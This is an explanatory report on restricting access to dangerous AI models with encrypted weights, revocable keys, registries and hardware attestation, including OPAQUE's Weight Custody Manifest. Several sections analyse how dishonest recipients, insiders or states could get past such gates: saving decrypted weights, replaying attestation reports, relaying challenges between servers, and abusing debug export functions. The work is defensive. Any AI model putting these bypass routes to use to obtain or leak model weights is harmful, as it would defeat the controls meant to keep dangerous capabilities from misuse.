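# Revocable cryptographic keys and registries for restricting who can run dangerous AI models

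## What is being gated, and why use keys that can be withdrawn?

Gating an AI model with revocable keys means distributing it in encrypted form, giving the decryption key only to approved people or machines, and keeping the power to withdraw that approval later. The proposal concerns models that could do serious harm if misused, but that researchers, hospitals or security teams have good reason to run on their own computers. Similar methods have long been used elsewhere. Web browsers check certificates that an issuer can cancel, film studios encrypt what they sell, and chip makers build processors that hide data from the machine's owner. No developer appears to have combined these methods into a working system against misuse. The closest is a 2026 developer preview meant to protect commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from related fields, some of which resemble the AI case more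 closely than others.

### Why nobody can recall an open release

A trained model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has those files in readable form and the necessary hardware can run the model, copy it and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release.

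A copy of a model file works as well as the original, and running it requires no contact with the developer, so the developer can't shut it off or log its use. Users also decide whether to install the developer's fixes. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes such removals as a significant barrier to casual users. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone rehosted or stored.

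Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection, because the refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, and further training on harmful examples can undo them. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

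All this would matter less if tests before release could establish that a model is safe. In February 2026 the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, pairs his remark with an admission from the developer Anthropic that month. After extensive evaluations, the company could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that releases a model openly has one chance to judge whether it is too dangerous to release. Keys that can be withdrawn would let the developer correct a mistaken judgement, provided that the withdrawal works.

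### Between the open download and the hosted service

Hosted access is the usual alternative to open release. Users send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers, but they never receive the weights. The provider can refuse a customer, watch for abuse or shut the service down. In early June 2026, according to Dawn, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was so complicated that the company took both models offline entirely. The episode increased interest in open models among customers who had depended on the hosted ones.

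*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes several writers' attempts to find a middle course between open and closed release. Solaiman describes release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, where each step toward openness gives up some control. Under Shevlane's "structured access", people use a model through an interface that lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Seger and colleagues advise against unrestricted release of the most capable systems and propose staged release and gated access instead.

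Gated distribution of encrypted weights falls between a hosted service and open weights. An approved person or organisation gets the file and runs it locally, but only with permission. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for models that run locally under their owner's control, argues that the present choice between these two options reflects a technical limitation as well as a business decision. Its example is a hospital that could run a diagnostic model on patient records without sending them to an outside company.

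Gating preserves some benefits of openness better than others. A hospital can still keep its data on its own premises when the model's weights are hidden from it. Research into how a model works internally is harder to preserve because some of it needs direct access to the weights, as Tse and colleagues note, and a gate that hides the weights blocks that access.

### Three kinds of model with high potential for abuse

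People already commonly use some image and video models to make sexual images and videos of real people without their consent. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of activity from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request such material, and identified 24,105 images and videos. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, against 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of that difference probably reflects where the researchers looked, since a prominent site in the earlier work allowed only celebrity targets. Their classifier for telling celebrities from others was also correct on only 88% of the 100 images they checked. The evidence that users depend on open models is clearer. The researchers attributed more than 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, both of which anyone can download.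 However, keeping a model on a provider's servers does not guarantee that the provider will prevent misuse. They also cite an estimate that users made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days with Grok, whose provider could have blocked them.

Much of this capability is distributed in small add-on files. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a model's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the adapted model uses W + BA. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, a rank-16 add-on stores about 262,000 values instead of 67 million, or 0.4% as many. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for depicting identifiable people, most of them LoRA add-ons, with about 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% targeted women. A gating scheme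 therefore has to consider every model artifact, meaning any file that carries a model's capability, not only the full set of weights.

Lawmakers have begun trying to keep such systems off the market. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban gives developers and app stores a reason to act, but it does not remove files already on private disks.

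Models with strong cyber-attack skills raise a different problem because they are useful to both attackers and defenders. Such a model can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, which could help criminals break into systems or help security teams repair the flaws first. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that one AI agent finished ahead of about 95% of the teams at a large hacking contest in 2025, and that underground markets now sell ready-made AI attack tools. Developers have since become more cautious. Zhang records that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, a predecessor of Mythos 5, from public release over cybersecurity concerns. Yet defenders are an obvious group to receive a gated model, because running it on their own infrastructure lets them adapt it and respond to incidents without relying on an outside provider.

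Biological design models learn from proteins or genomes much as chatbots learn from text. They can predict molecular properties, evaluate mutations and generate proteins, genes or longer genomic sequences, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). These abilities can speed up medical research but could also help someone alter the traits of a pathogen. The review reports an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 82.5% had at least one open-source component and 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. It is too late to gate the fully open tools, so gating could apply only to their successors. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills in AI agents, discusses an earlier proposal to keep the riskiest capabilities out of widely available models and offer them to accredited researchers after identity checks. Revocable keys are one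 possible way to do this.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, so the file is 140 gigabytes. The developer wants 200 approved laboratories to run the model on their own machines. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a laboratory or a thief could copy the file in about 19 minutes.

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble the file and to restore it. The key is often only 32 bytes long, but that allows 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys, which is far too many to try. This method is fast enough to encrypt 140 gigabytes. The difficulty is getting the key to each laboratory without anyone else seeing it.

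Public-key encryption addresses that difficulty. Each laboratory generates a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Because this method is slow on large files, engineers usually encrypt the file with a 32-byte symmetric key, then encrypt that key with the recipient's public key.

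Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The developer computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to make this check on open-weight models, because someone may have tampered with a model on its way to them. The signature shows where a file came from but doesn't restrict its use. But a developer can sign a permission in the same way, such as one allowing laboratory 12 to run the model until Friday, and nobody can forge it without the developer's private key.

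But a public key is only a number, so an impostor could offer one in laboratory 12's name. To prevent this, an issuer signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder until a particular date. The issuer's own key may have a certificate from a higher issuer, and so on up to a root key that the checker trusts in advance. With this chain of trust, the checker doesn't have to know all 200 laboratories, but the chain fails if a thief obtains the private key of any issuer in it.

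Revocation is the issuer's declaration, before the expiry date, that a key or certificate is no longer valid. The issuer can publish a signed list of withdrawn certificates or answer queries one at a time. Revocation does not change the key itself, so a private key that could decrypt a file before can still decrypt any copy the holder saved. Revocation takes effect only where someone checks the certificate's status and refuses a revoked one. This suits web users, who check certificates to protect themselves from impostors, but a laboratory that has lost its approval would benefit if the check failed, and the computer making the check may be on its own premises.

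### Four places to put the gate

If the developer finds after six months that laboratory 12 has misused the model, the developer's options depend on where it placed the check.

The simplest gate controls who can get the model's weights. Applicants identify themselves, and the developer lets those it approves download the file. If the weights are unencrypted, the developer has no technical control over them after the download. Removing a laboratory from the approved list stops it from downloading the weights again, but the copy it already has still works.

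If decryption is gated, the encrypted 140-gigabyte file can sit on a public server because it is useless without the key. A service called a key broker checks each request against the developer's policy and decides who receives the key. The developer can now shut out a laboratory that has not yet asked for it. But Laboratory 12 decrypted the model months ago, and if it saved the result to an ordinary disk, it can still use the model after the key is withdrawn.

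The developer can also require permission each time someone starts running the model. That would stop laboratory 12 at its next restart, but a machine that never restarts would keep running the model. A gate on continued running prevents this by making the permission expire. If laboratories must renew every 24 hours, the developer can decline laboratory 12's next renewal, and the laboratory loses the model within a day.

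Controlling whether a model can start or keep running is demanding because the readable weights must never leave an environment that enforces the check. Anyone who has them can run them with other software that skips the check. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about a model inside a simple wrapper that verifies a signature before each answer, since a user who can see the code can find the check and remove it. Designers therefore turn to trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner. They also turn to attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about what it is and what software it has loaded.

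### Who might try to get past it

An outsider, who has no approval and no key, could be a curious amateur or a criminal group. Outsiders would likely gain access by intercepting the file, stealing a key or waiting for someone else to leak the model. Encryption protects well against interception. How much harm an outsider could do with a leaked copy depends on the model. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. That barrier doesn't apply to image models that run on a home computer.

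A dishonest recipient is harder to stop because it has passed the vetting, received a valid key and installed the model on a machine it controls. A single leak could be enough to turn the gated model into an open one, and the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of the 200 laboratories had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking readable weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At 0.1% each, it would still be about 18%. These rates are invented, and they cover thefts from careless laboratories as well as deliberate leaks by corrupt ones.

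An insider at the developer may not need to get past the gate, because the weights are readable before they are encrypted. Someone with access to the signing keys could also approve a fictitious 201st laboratory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some companies have committed to protecting their weights against insiders and cybercrime syndicates, while others have made no public security commitments.

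A state can combine these methods. It can recruit an insider, break into a recipient's network, order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over keys, or pay specialists to take a processor apart. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and well-resourced attackers. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this offers limited reassurance because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

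## How are encrypted models distributed and registered?

### One encrypted file for 200 laboratories

Envelope encryption, the two-step method described earlier, lets a developer distribute the same encrypted model to every recipient, because only the key has to be encrypted separately for each one. If the developer in the earlier example encrypted its 140-gigabyte model separately for each of the 200 laboratories, it would have to store 28 terabytes of files that all contain the same model.

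Housley (2009), in *Cryptographic Message Syntax*, sets out the procedure as an internet standard. For this model it works as follows:

1. The developer generates a random 32-byte data key.
2. It encrypts the 140-gigabyte file with that key.
3. It encrypts the data key with laboratory 1's public key, then separately with laboratory 2's, and so on. Engineers call this wrapping the key.
4. It publishes the encrypted model together with the 200 wrapped keys.
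5. Laboratory 12 opens its own wrapped key with its private key, and uses the data key inside to decrypt the model.

With 2,048-bit RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, a wrapped key is 256 bytes, so all 200 take up about 51 kilobytes. If the developer approves a 201st laboratory, it wraps the same data key once more and adds 256 bytes. The encrypted model stays the same, and the other laboratories don't have to do anything. AWS's *About data encryption*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends envelopes because a company can re-encrypt the small data keys and leave the data alone when access arrangements change.

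The drawback is that all 200 laboratories have the same data key. Someone who extracts it can send it to a friend as 64 typed characters, and the friend can download the encrypted model from the public server. Sending the key is much easier to hide than a 140-gigabyte transfer. Nobody could tell from the leaked key which laboratory it came from, either. Giving each laboratory a different data key would identify the source, but the developer would again have to make 200 encrypted copies.

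The procedure above also gives the developer no way to revoke access, because laboratory 12 can unwrap its key offline at any time. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes an alternative in which the wrapping key never leaves a central service. The customer sends a wrapped data key to the service, which unwraps it and sends it back. Google's service accepts at most 64 kibibytes at a time, so it handles only keys, and the customer encrypts the data locally. Google Cloud points out that a central service provides a single place to audit and restrict access. For a gated model, this service would be the key broker, and it could refuse laboratory 12's next request. The developer could also avoid depending on one broker by using AWS software that wraps the same data key under several wrapping keys.

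### CryptoTensors, an encrypted model format

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of envelope into Safetensors, a file format that many developers already use to publish models. The researchers, from Huawei and two Chinese universities, wanted to protect commercial models and models trained on sensitive data such as medical records. A Safetensors file stores a model's weights in blocks called tensors (a single matrix, for example), after a header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position. Software reads the header first and then loads only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor separately.

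Each tensor has its own random data key, and one master key encrypts all the data keys. The header stores the encrypted data keys, the address where software can obtain the master key, the access policies, and a digital signature. One policy applies to the software that loads the model on the recipient's machine, and another to the key broker.

When laboratory 12 opens the file, its software checks the signature, applies the local policy, and sends the header to the broker with information about the machine. The broker checks the signature again and applies its own policy before returning the master key. The software then decrypts each tensor when the model first uses it.

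Zhu and colleagues tested the format on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, using two common programs for running models. Encryption added only 178 kilobytes to the file, but loading took much longer.

| Program | Loading time, unencrypted | Loading time, encrypted | Output speed, unencrypted | Output speed, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s | 10.3 tokens/s | 10.4 tokens/s |
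| vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

Output speed barely changed because the software finishes decrypting before the model starts to generate text. If loading time grows in proportion to size, the 140-gigabyte model would take about four minutes to load, which matters little to a laboratory that loads it once and runs it for weeks. Better software could probably shorten this. When the researchers timed one tensor of about 300 mebibytes, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and copying data took most of the rest.

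The table probably also exaggerates the relative slowdown. Loading this model in 7.6 seconds means reading more than 8 gigabytes per second, which is far too fast for the test server's mechanical hard disk, so the file was presumably already in memory. Reading it from that disk for the first time would add several minutes to the loading time of both versions.

The format also allows a developer to encrypt only some of the tensors. For an 8-billion-parameter model, encrypting a random 10% of them added about 5% to the time needed to save the file. The test measured only time and memory. The more important question for a dangerous model is whether someone with the other 90% could repair it through further training, and this remains unknown.

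CryptoTensors protects a model from someone who has the file but no key. Zhu and colleagues assume the broker is trustworthy and don't cover how to protect the broker or key distribution. The format does little to stop a dishonest recipient who has a valid key. Once the broker approves laboratory 12, the master key arrives on a computer the laboratory controls, and the decrypted tensors stay in ordinary memory for reuse. The laboratory can copy either. It can also edit the loading software to skip the local policy, or send the broker false information about its machine unless the hardware signs that information.

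*SECNEURON* (2025), another research design, encrypts parts of a model so that different keys unlock different tasks. It is meant to let a developer license particular abilities to each client, or let a phone turn off social content when it enters child mode, without downloading the model again. A developer using it this way would have to track which abilities each recipient's key unlocks.

### What a signature adds

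Encryption limits who can read a file, but recipients still need a signature to check where it came from. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) is a model-signing guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. CoSAI recommends that the publisher hash every file, list the hashes in a manifest, and sign the manifest. The recipient then checks the signature, recomputes the hashes, and compares them with the manifest.

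NVIDIA keeps the manifest and signature in a separate bundle, so the model files do not change. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has included such a signature with every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Any recipient who checked the signature would detect any changes a hosting site had made to the model.

An insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, so CoSAI advises publishers to sign it as early as possible and recipients to check it again just before loading. CoSAI also warns that attackers who obtain a long-lived signing key can use it to sign malicious files, and points to short-lived certificates as an emerging remedy.

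A valid signature does not mean that a model is safe, and CoSAI notes that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can sign additional claims, such as a test score, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe them. CoSAI also lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, because a company could not falsely present its model as the work of a publisher that signs everything. Signing would not stop a thief from deleting the separate signature and sharing the files.

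A gated model needs both encryption and a signature. Anyone can obtain Laboratory 12's public key, so an attacker could use it to encrypt a sabotaged model and send the laboratory a working envelope. The laboratory could detect the substitution by checking for the developer's signature. CryptoTensors signs only the header, but the header contains a short authentication code for each encrypted tensor, so decryption fails if someone has altered that tensor.

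### What a registry would have to record

Months after release, the developer has to know which laboratories have which files, and on what terms. No developer appears to run a registry of this kind for gated models. For the 200 laboratories, it might contain the following:

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact hash | Hashes of the encrypted file and of the readable weights | Identifies exact copies |
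| Derived versions | "4-bit version, made from the original on 10 February" | Connects altered files to their source |
| Recipient | Laboratory 12, its public key and a responsible person | Shows who received permission |
| Approved machines | Eight servers and the software they may run | Tells the broker where it may release a key |
| Status | Active, suspended, revoked or expired, with the date | Tells the broker whether to refuse |
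| Reason for change | "Suspected leak", with the name of the official who decided | Supports appeals and investigations |

The registry needs two hashes. A laboratory can check its download against the hash of the encrypted file, but that hash changes whenever the developer encrypts the model again. The hash of the readable weights stays the same, so an investigator could use it to confirm that a leaked file is the gated model. The reason for a change in the registry also affects how urgent the response is. If laboratory 12 forgot to renew its paperwork, the developer can wait for a reply, but a suspected leak requires an immediate search for copies.

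Sharif (2026) proposes formats for some of these records in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026. Its deployment record links a model's hash to a particular installation, a signing key and evidence from the hardware. If a signing key is compromised, the provider publishes a signed revocation notice. Sharif designed these records to help customers check which model produced an answer, so the records have no field for who may receive a model. A gating registry would have to add one.

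Anyone who can edit the registry could also rewrite its history, for example to hide that the developer ignored a warning about laboratory 12. An append-only log makes such changes detectable. Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. With four entries, the operator computes a hash of each one, h₁ to h₄, and then combines them using a hash function H:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

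root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator signs and publishes the root. If the operator later edits entry 3, h₃, h₃₄ and the root all change. Anyone who kept the old root can see that the records no longer match it. New entries also change the root, but the operator can provide a short proof that the larger tree contains the old entries unchanged.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator only has to supply h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone with the entry can then use these hashes to compute the root. The number of hashes in a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

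Sharif uses the same structure to prove that a document was in a training set without revealing the other documents. A registry could similarly conceal which laboratories hold a dangerous model, since a public list would help thieves. It could publish hashes of the entries and show the full records only to auditors. Each entry would need a random number added before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could hash the names of likely laboratories and look for a match.

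The log works only if outsiders save the roots and compare them, because a dishonest operator could show different histories to different people. The log also preserves false entries. The corrupt insider described earlier could still register a fictitious 201st laboratory, but could not easily erase the entry afterwards.

### A certificate for deployments

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes using certificates and public logs to authorise AI systems to operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. The assessment covers the whole deployment, including the model, its data, the actions it can take, human oversight, shutdown controls and the intended use. The same model could therefore pass for routing freight and fail for hospital triage.

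An assessor scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings, every score must reach a threshold that depends on the jurisdiction and the field. With a threshold of 70, a system that scored 40 on human control and 90 on everything else would fail. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but the rule requires a high score, so it only makes sense if a higher risk score means less risk.

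A deployment that passes receives a signed certificate. It states the permitted scope, any conditions, the policy version, the expiry date and the revocation status, and includes a hash of the evidence behind the decision. The issuer can withdraw the certificate if a serious incident occurs, the evidence turns out to be wrong, the system changes beyond its approved scope, or regulators raise the thresholds. The issuer announces the withdrawal in a public log. A model registry could use the same reasons for withdrawal.

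A hash reveals whether someone edited an audit report after filing it, but a report that was false from the beginning will still match its hash. Saparning's further claim that hashing would expose fake audits therefore goes too far.

The certificate does not by itself stop a file from running. Saparning relies on regulators, buyers and especially insurers to enforce it, with insurers refusing to cover a system without a valid certificate. This might work well with a hospital, which cannot easily operate without insurance. But a criminal group does not need liability cover, and a laboratory with readable weights can still start the model after its certificate lapses. The certificate would become a technical control only if the key broker checked it before releasing a key, and even then only for recipients who still needed a key. Saparning presents a specification but no trial showing how insurers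 or operators would respond.

### Altered copies and old keys

A registry that identifies files by their hashes can match only exact copies, because any change to a file changes its hash. It would not match a version that laboratory 12 had fine-tuned, or one that had been quantised. Quantisation is a common form of compression that stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the model from 140 gigabytes to about 35.

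Honest recipients can keep the registry up to date. CoSAI advises publishers to sign every new version they make by retraining, fine-tuning, quantisation or distillation (training one model to imitate another). For a quantised file, Sharif would record the hash of the original, the hash of the new file, the tool that made it, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors could be a sign that someone tampered with the weights during quantisation.

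These links also help with revocation. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability in the original model, it can suspend all the versions derived from that model. If only laboratory 7 has broken the rules, the developer can suspend only that laboratory's versions.

A dishonest recipient would not register anything. Laboratory 12 could alter the weights slightly and upload them under another name, and a hosting site that compared the upload with a list of hashes would find no match. Other methods look for similarities between models or for watermarks hidden in the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that people can get around these methods with some effort, but that the methods could still be useful, as fingerprints are in criminal investigations. They could help the developer trace a leak.

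Changing the keys also has limits. Suspending laboratory 12 would not affect a model it had already decrypted. If the laboratory had saved the data key, it could also decrypt the public file again without the broker's help.

The developer could respond by re-encrypting the model with a new data key, which would take about 20 seconds at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured for encryption alone. The developer would then wrap the new key for the other 199 laboratories, and any that wanted the new file would have to download another 140 gigabytes. But laboratory 12 could still open its old encrypted copy with the old key. The new key would protect only versions it did not already have, such as a later update. To withdraw the current version, the developer would need to have hidden both the data key and the readable weights from the laboratory since the first day.

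## How does a machine prove that it may receive the key?

Laboratory 12's server needs both the data key and the readable weights to run the model, so it has to hide them from the people who own and administer it. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) hide them. Before the key broker sends the key, the developer also needs proof that they will be hidden, which attestation provides.

### Hiding a model from the server's owner

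On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read any program's memory. Many servers also run a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, and its operator can read the memory of them all. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two TEEs for processors, prevent this by creating confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts the memory of each confidential virtual machine with a separate temporary key (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

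Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), however, and a GPU needs the weights unencrypted to calculate with them. NVIDIA therefore built a confidential mode into its data-centre GPUs, starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys at startup and encrypt the data they exchange. A firewall blocks the rest of the server from the part of GPU memory that holds the weights.

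Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by trying to read all 16 megabytes of the address space through which a server normally reaches the GPU's control settings. With the confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 0.02% did, which came to 1,042 fields. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those fields do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is a risk. The researchers also found that some information about the commands sent to the GPU, though not their contents, crossed the link unencrypted. A hostile administrator could use it to follow what the GPU was doing, and might be able to repeat or drop commands.

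According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory, and the hardware controls which software may read them. Encrypting that memory would slow down every step, because the chip reads the weights constantly. Companies sometimes describe the memory of the same chips as encrypted, as Corvex (2026) does in announcing a product that protects commercial weights on other people's servers. The difference would matter if an attacker could open the chip's packaging and reach the memory directly, which Gu and colleagues list among the attacks that NVIDIA's design does not cover.

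### From a fused key to a signed report

Any computer could claim to have a working TEE, so the claim needs a signature that only genuine hardware can make. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU, where ordinary software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it combines this private key with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, to produce a second key pair called the attestation key. The burned-in key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report.

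Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA's software checks such a report. It first collects five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root, through the individual GPU and its product line. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. If none has, it requests the report, which contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of the values that approved versions should produce, and the GPU fails the check if any measurement doesn't match.

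The program that will load the model runs in the confidential virtual machine, which the GPU's report does not cover. Evidence about that program has to come from the main processor. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes the processor's report as a signed measurement of the machine's loaded code and initial state. A developer needs both reports, because with only the processor's, it could send the key to a machine whose GPU protections were switched off.

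This process requires a great deal of trust in the chip makers. NVIDIA creates the GPU's key, certifies it, publishes the expected measurements and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence also depends on how well the TEE works and how current the reference values are. If the developer's list still includes a software version with a known flaw, a server running that version will pass the check.

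### Releasing a key with the Weight Custody Manifest

Several companies have built key release systems that use these reports. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a key broker checks a machine before releasing the decryption key, and Corvex's product includes the same step. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside TEEs, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), the developer preview mentioned at the beginning.

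Confidential computing usually protects a customer's data from the company that runs the servers. WCM instead "protects the model from the customer", as OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, put it in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. A gate against misuse would also have to treat an approved recipient as a possible thief, so the two are technically similar. The consequences of failure differ, because a company can sue a customer that leaks its commercial model and perhaps recover some of the loss, but a lawsuit would not bring back a dangerous model.

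Siddique explains the protocol in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Two parties sign the manifest: the builder of the model and a custodian, which operates the key broker. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software, the program that loads the model and answers requests. It also states what evidence the hardware must supply. If laboratory 12 wanted to start the 140-gigabyte model under this system, the exchange would go like this:

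1. The laboratory's server starts the serving software in a confidential virtual machine and asks the broker for a challenge.
2. The broker sends a new random number, which it will accept only once.
3. The serving software creates a temporary pair of transport keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. The processor, and the GPU if the policy requires it, supply signed evidence tied to the challenge, the software's measurement and the public transport key.
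5. The broker confirms that it trusts the manifest. It then checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and challenge, and compares the measurement with the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the public transport key and sends it to the server.

In simplified form, the server sends a report and the broker sends a reply:

report = Sign(m, n, P)

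reply = Encrypt(P, K)

Here m is the measurement, n is the challenge, P is the public transport key and K is the key to the model. The attestation key signs m, n and P, so any later change to them invalidates the report.

The challenge prevents laboratory 12 from reusing an old report. Without the challenge, the laboratory could record a report from an approved server, install different software, and send the recording whenever it wanted the key.

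The transport key prevents a modified server from using an approved server's report to obtain the model's key. Laboratory 12 could run the approved software on one server and a modified version, built to save the weights, on another. The modified server could request the model's key, forward the broker's challenge to the approved server, and pass back the genuine report. Every check would succeed, but the broker would encrypt the model's key for the approved server, so the modified one couldn't decrypt it. If the modified server put its own transport key in the report, the signature would no longer match. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), Knauth and colleagues applied the same principle in 2018, when they linked the public key of a secure internet connection to an attested TEE.

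The broker must also decide in advance which manifests to trust. Otherwise, laboratory 12 could write a manifest that approved its modified software, sign it with its own keys, and present a policy whose signatures were all valid.

None of these checks establishes who owns the machine. The broker would have to consult the registry to find out. Each GPU's certificate is unique, so the entry for laboratory 12 could list the GPUs in its eight approved servers, and the broker could refuse any others. Attestation also doesn't reveal where a machine is, so a server that the laboratory had shipped to another country could still pass. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes filling this gap by using timing measurements to identify a GPU and tie it to a network location.

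After the key's initial release, WCM also requires the server to renew its authorisation regularly. If the server fails to do so, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

### One changed measurement and 91 test cases

Siddique tested WCM's public example with two requests under the same manifest. The first contained the approved measurement, and the broker released the key. The second contained a different measurement, representing an altered version of the serving software, and the broker refused because it was not on the approved list. Each request had its own fresh challenge, so an expired challenge could not have caused the refusal.

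The test's broker and server were parts of a single ordinary Python program, the attestation evidence was synthetic, and the key was a placeholder. The test used no TEE or model and left out the encrypted delivery of the key. It shows only that the software correctly looks up a measurement in a list and acts on the result. Someone trying to steal a model would be more likely to attack the hardware or the serving software than this lookup.

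OPAQUE also published 91 test cases, and its reference software passed all of them. They cover signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key while the model runs, and records of derived models. Help Net Security reports that they fall into four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. The cases involving processor reports use synthetic root certificates. The suite does not check the cryptography of GPU evidence, which is a large omission because the system is meant to protect weights that spend most of their time in a GPU.

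Siddique describes the results as a self-test, not an independent certification. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is more relevant evidence, but it relies on the company's own account. The company also reports that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files. Matching builds make it easier to detect tampering with the software before release, but they don't test whether the hardware keeps data secret.

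Even a successful test on real hardware would not solve the problem of stolen attestation keys. If an attacker has extracted a chip's key, the broker cannot tell the attacker's signatures from the chip's own.

### When approved software leaks the model

A measurement identifies software as a fingerprint identifies a person, but it does not show how the software behaves. Siddique points out that attesting a program with an approved export function does not remove that function. If the approved serving software had a debugging command that saved the weights to disk, laboratory 12 could start the software, pass every check, and use the command.

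The developer would therefore have to examine the software for every way weights or keys could get out. It would have to repeat much of this work after each update, because a new version has a new measurement. Laboratories would want updates quickly, particularly security fixes, but a developer that hurried its review could approve a version with a new leak. NVIDIA lists application flaws among the risks its design does not cover. An attacker could exploit such a flaw to take control of the software after it started, without changing the measurement the processor recorded at launch.

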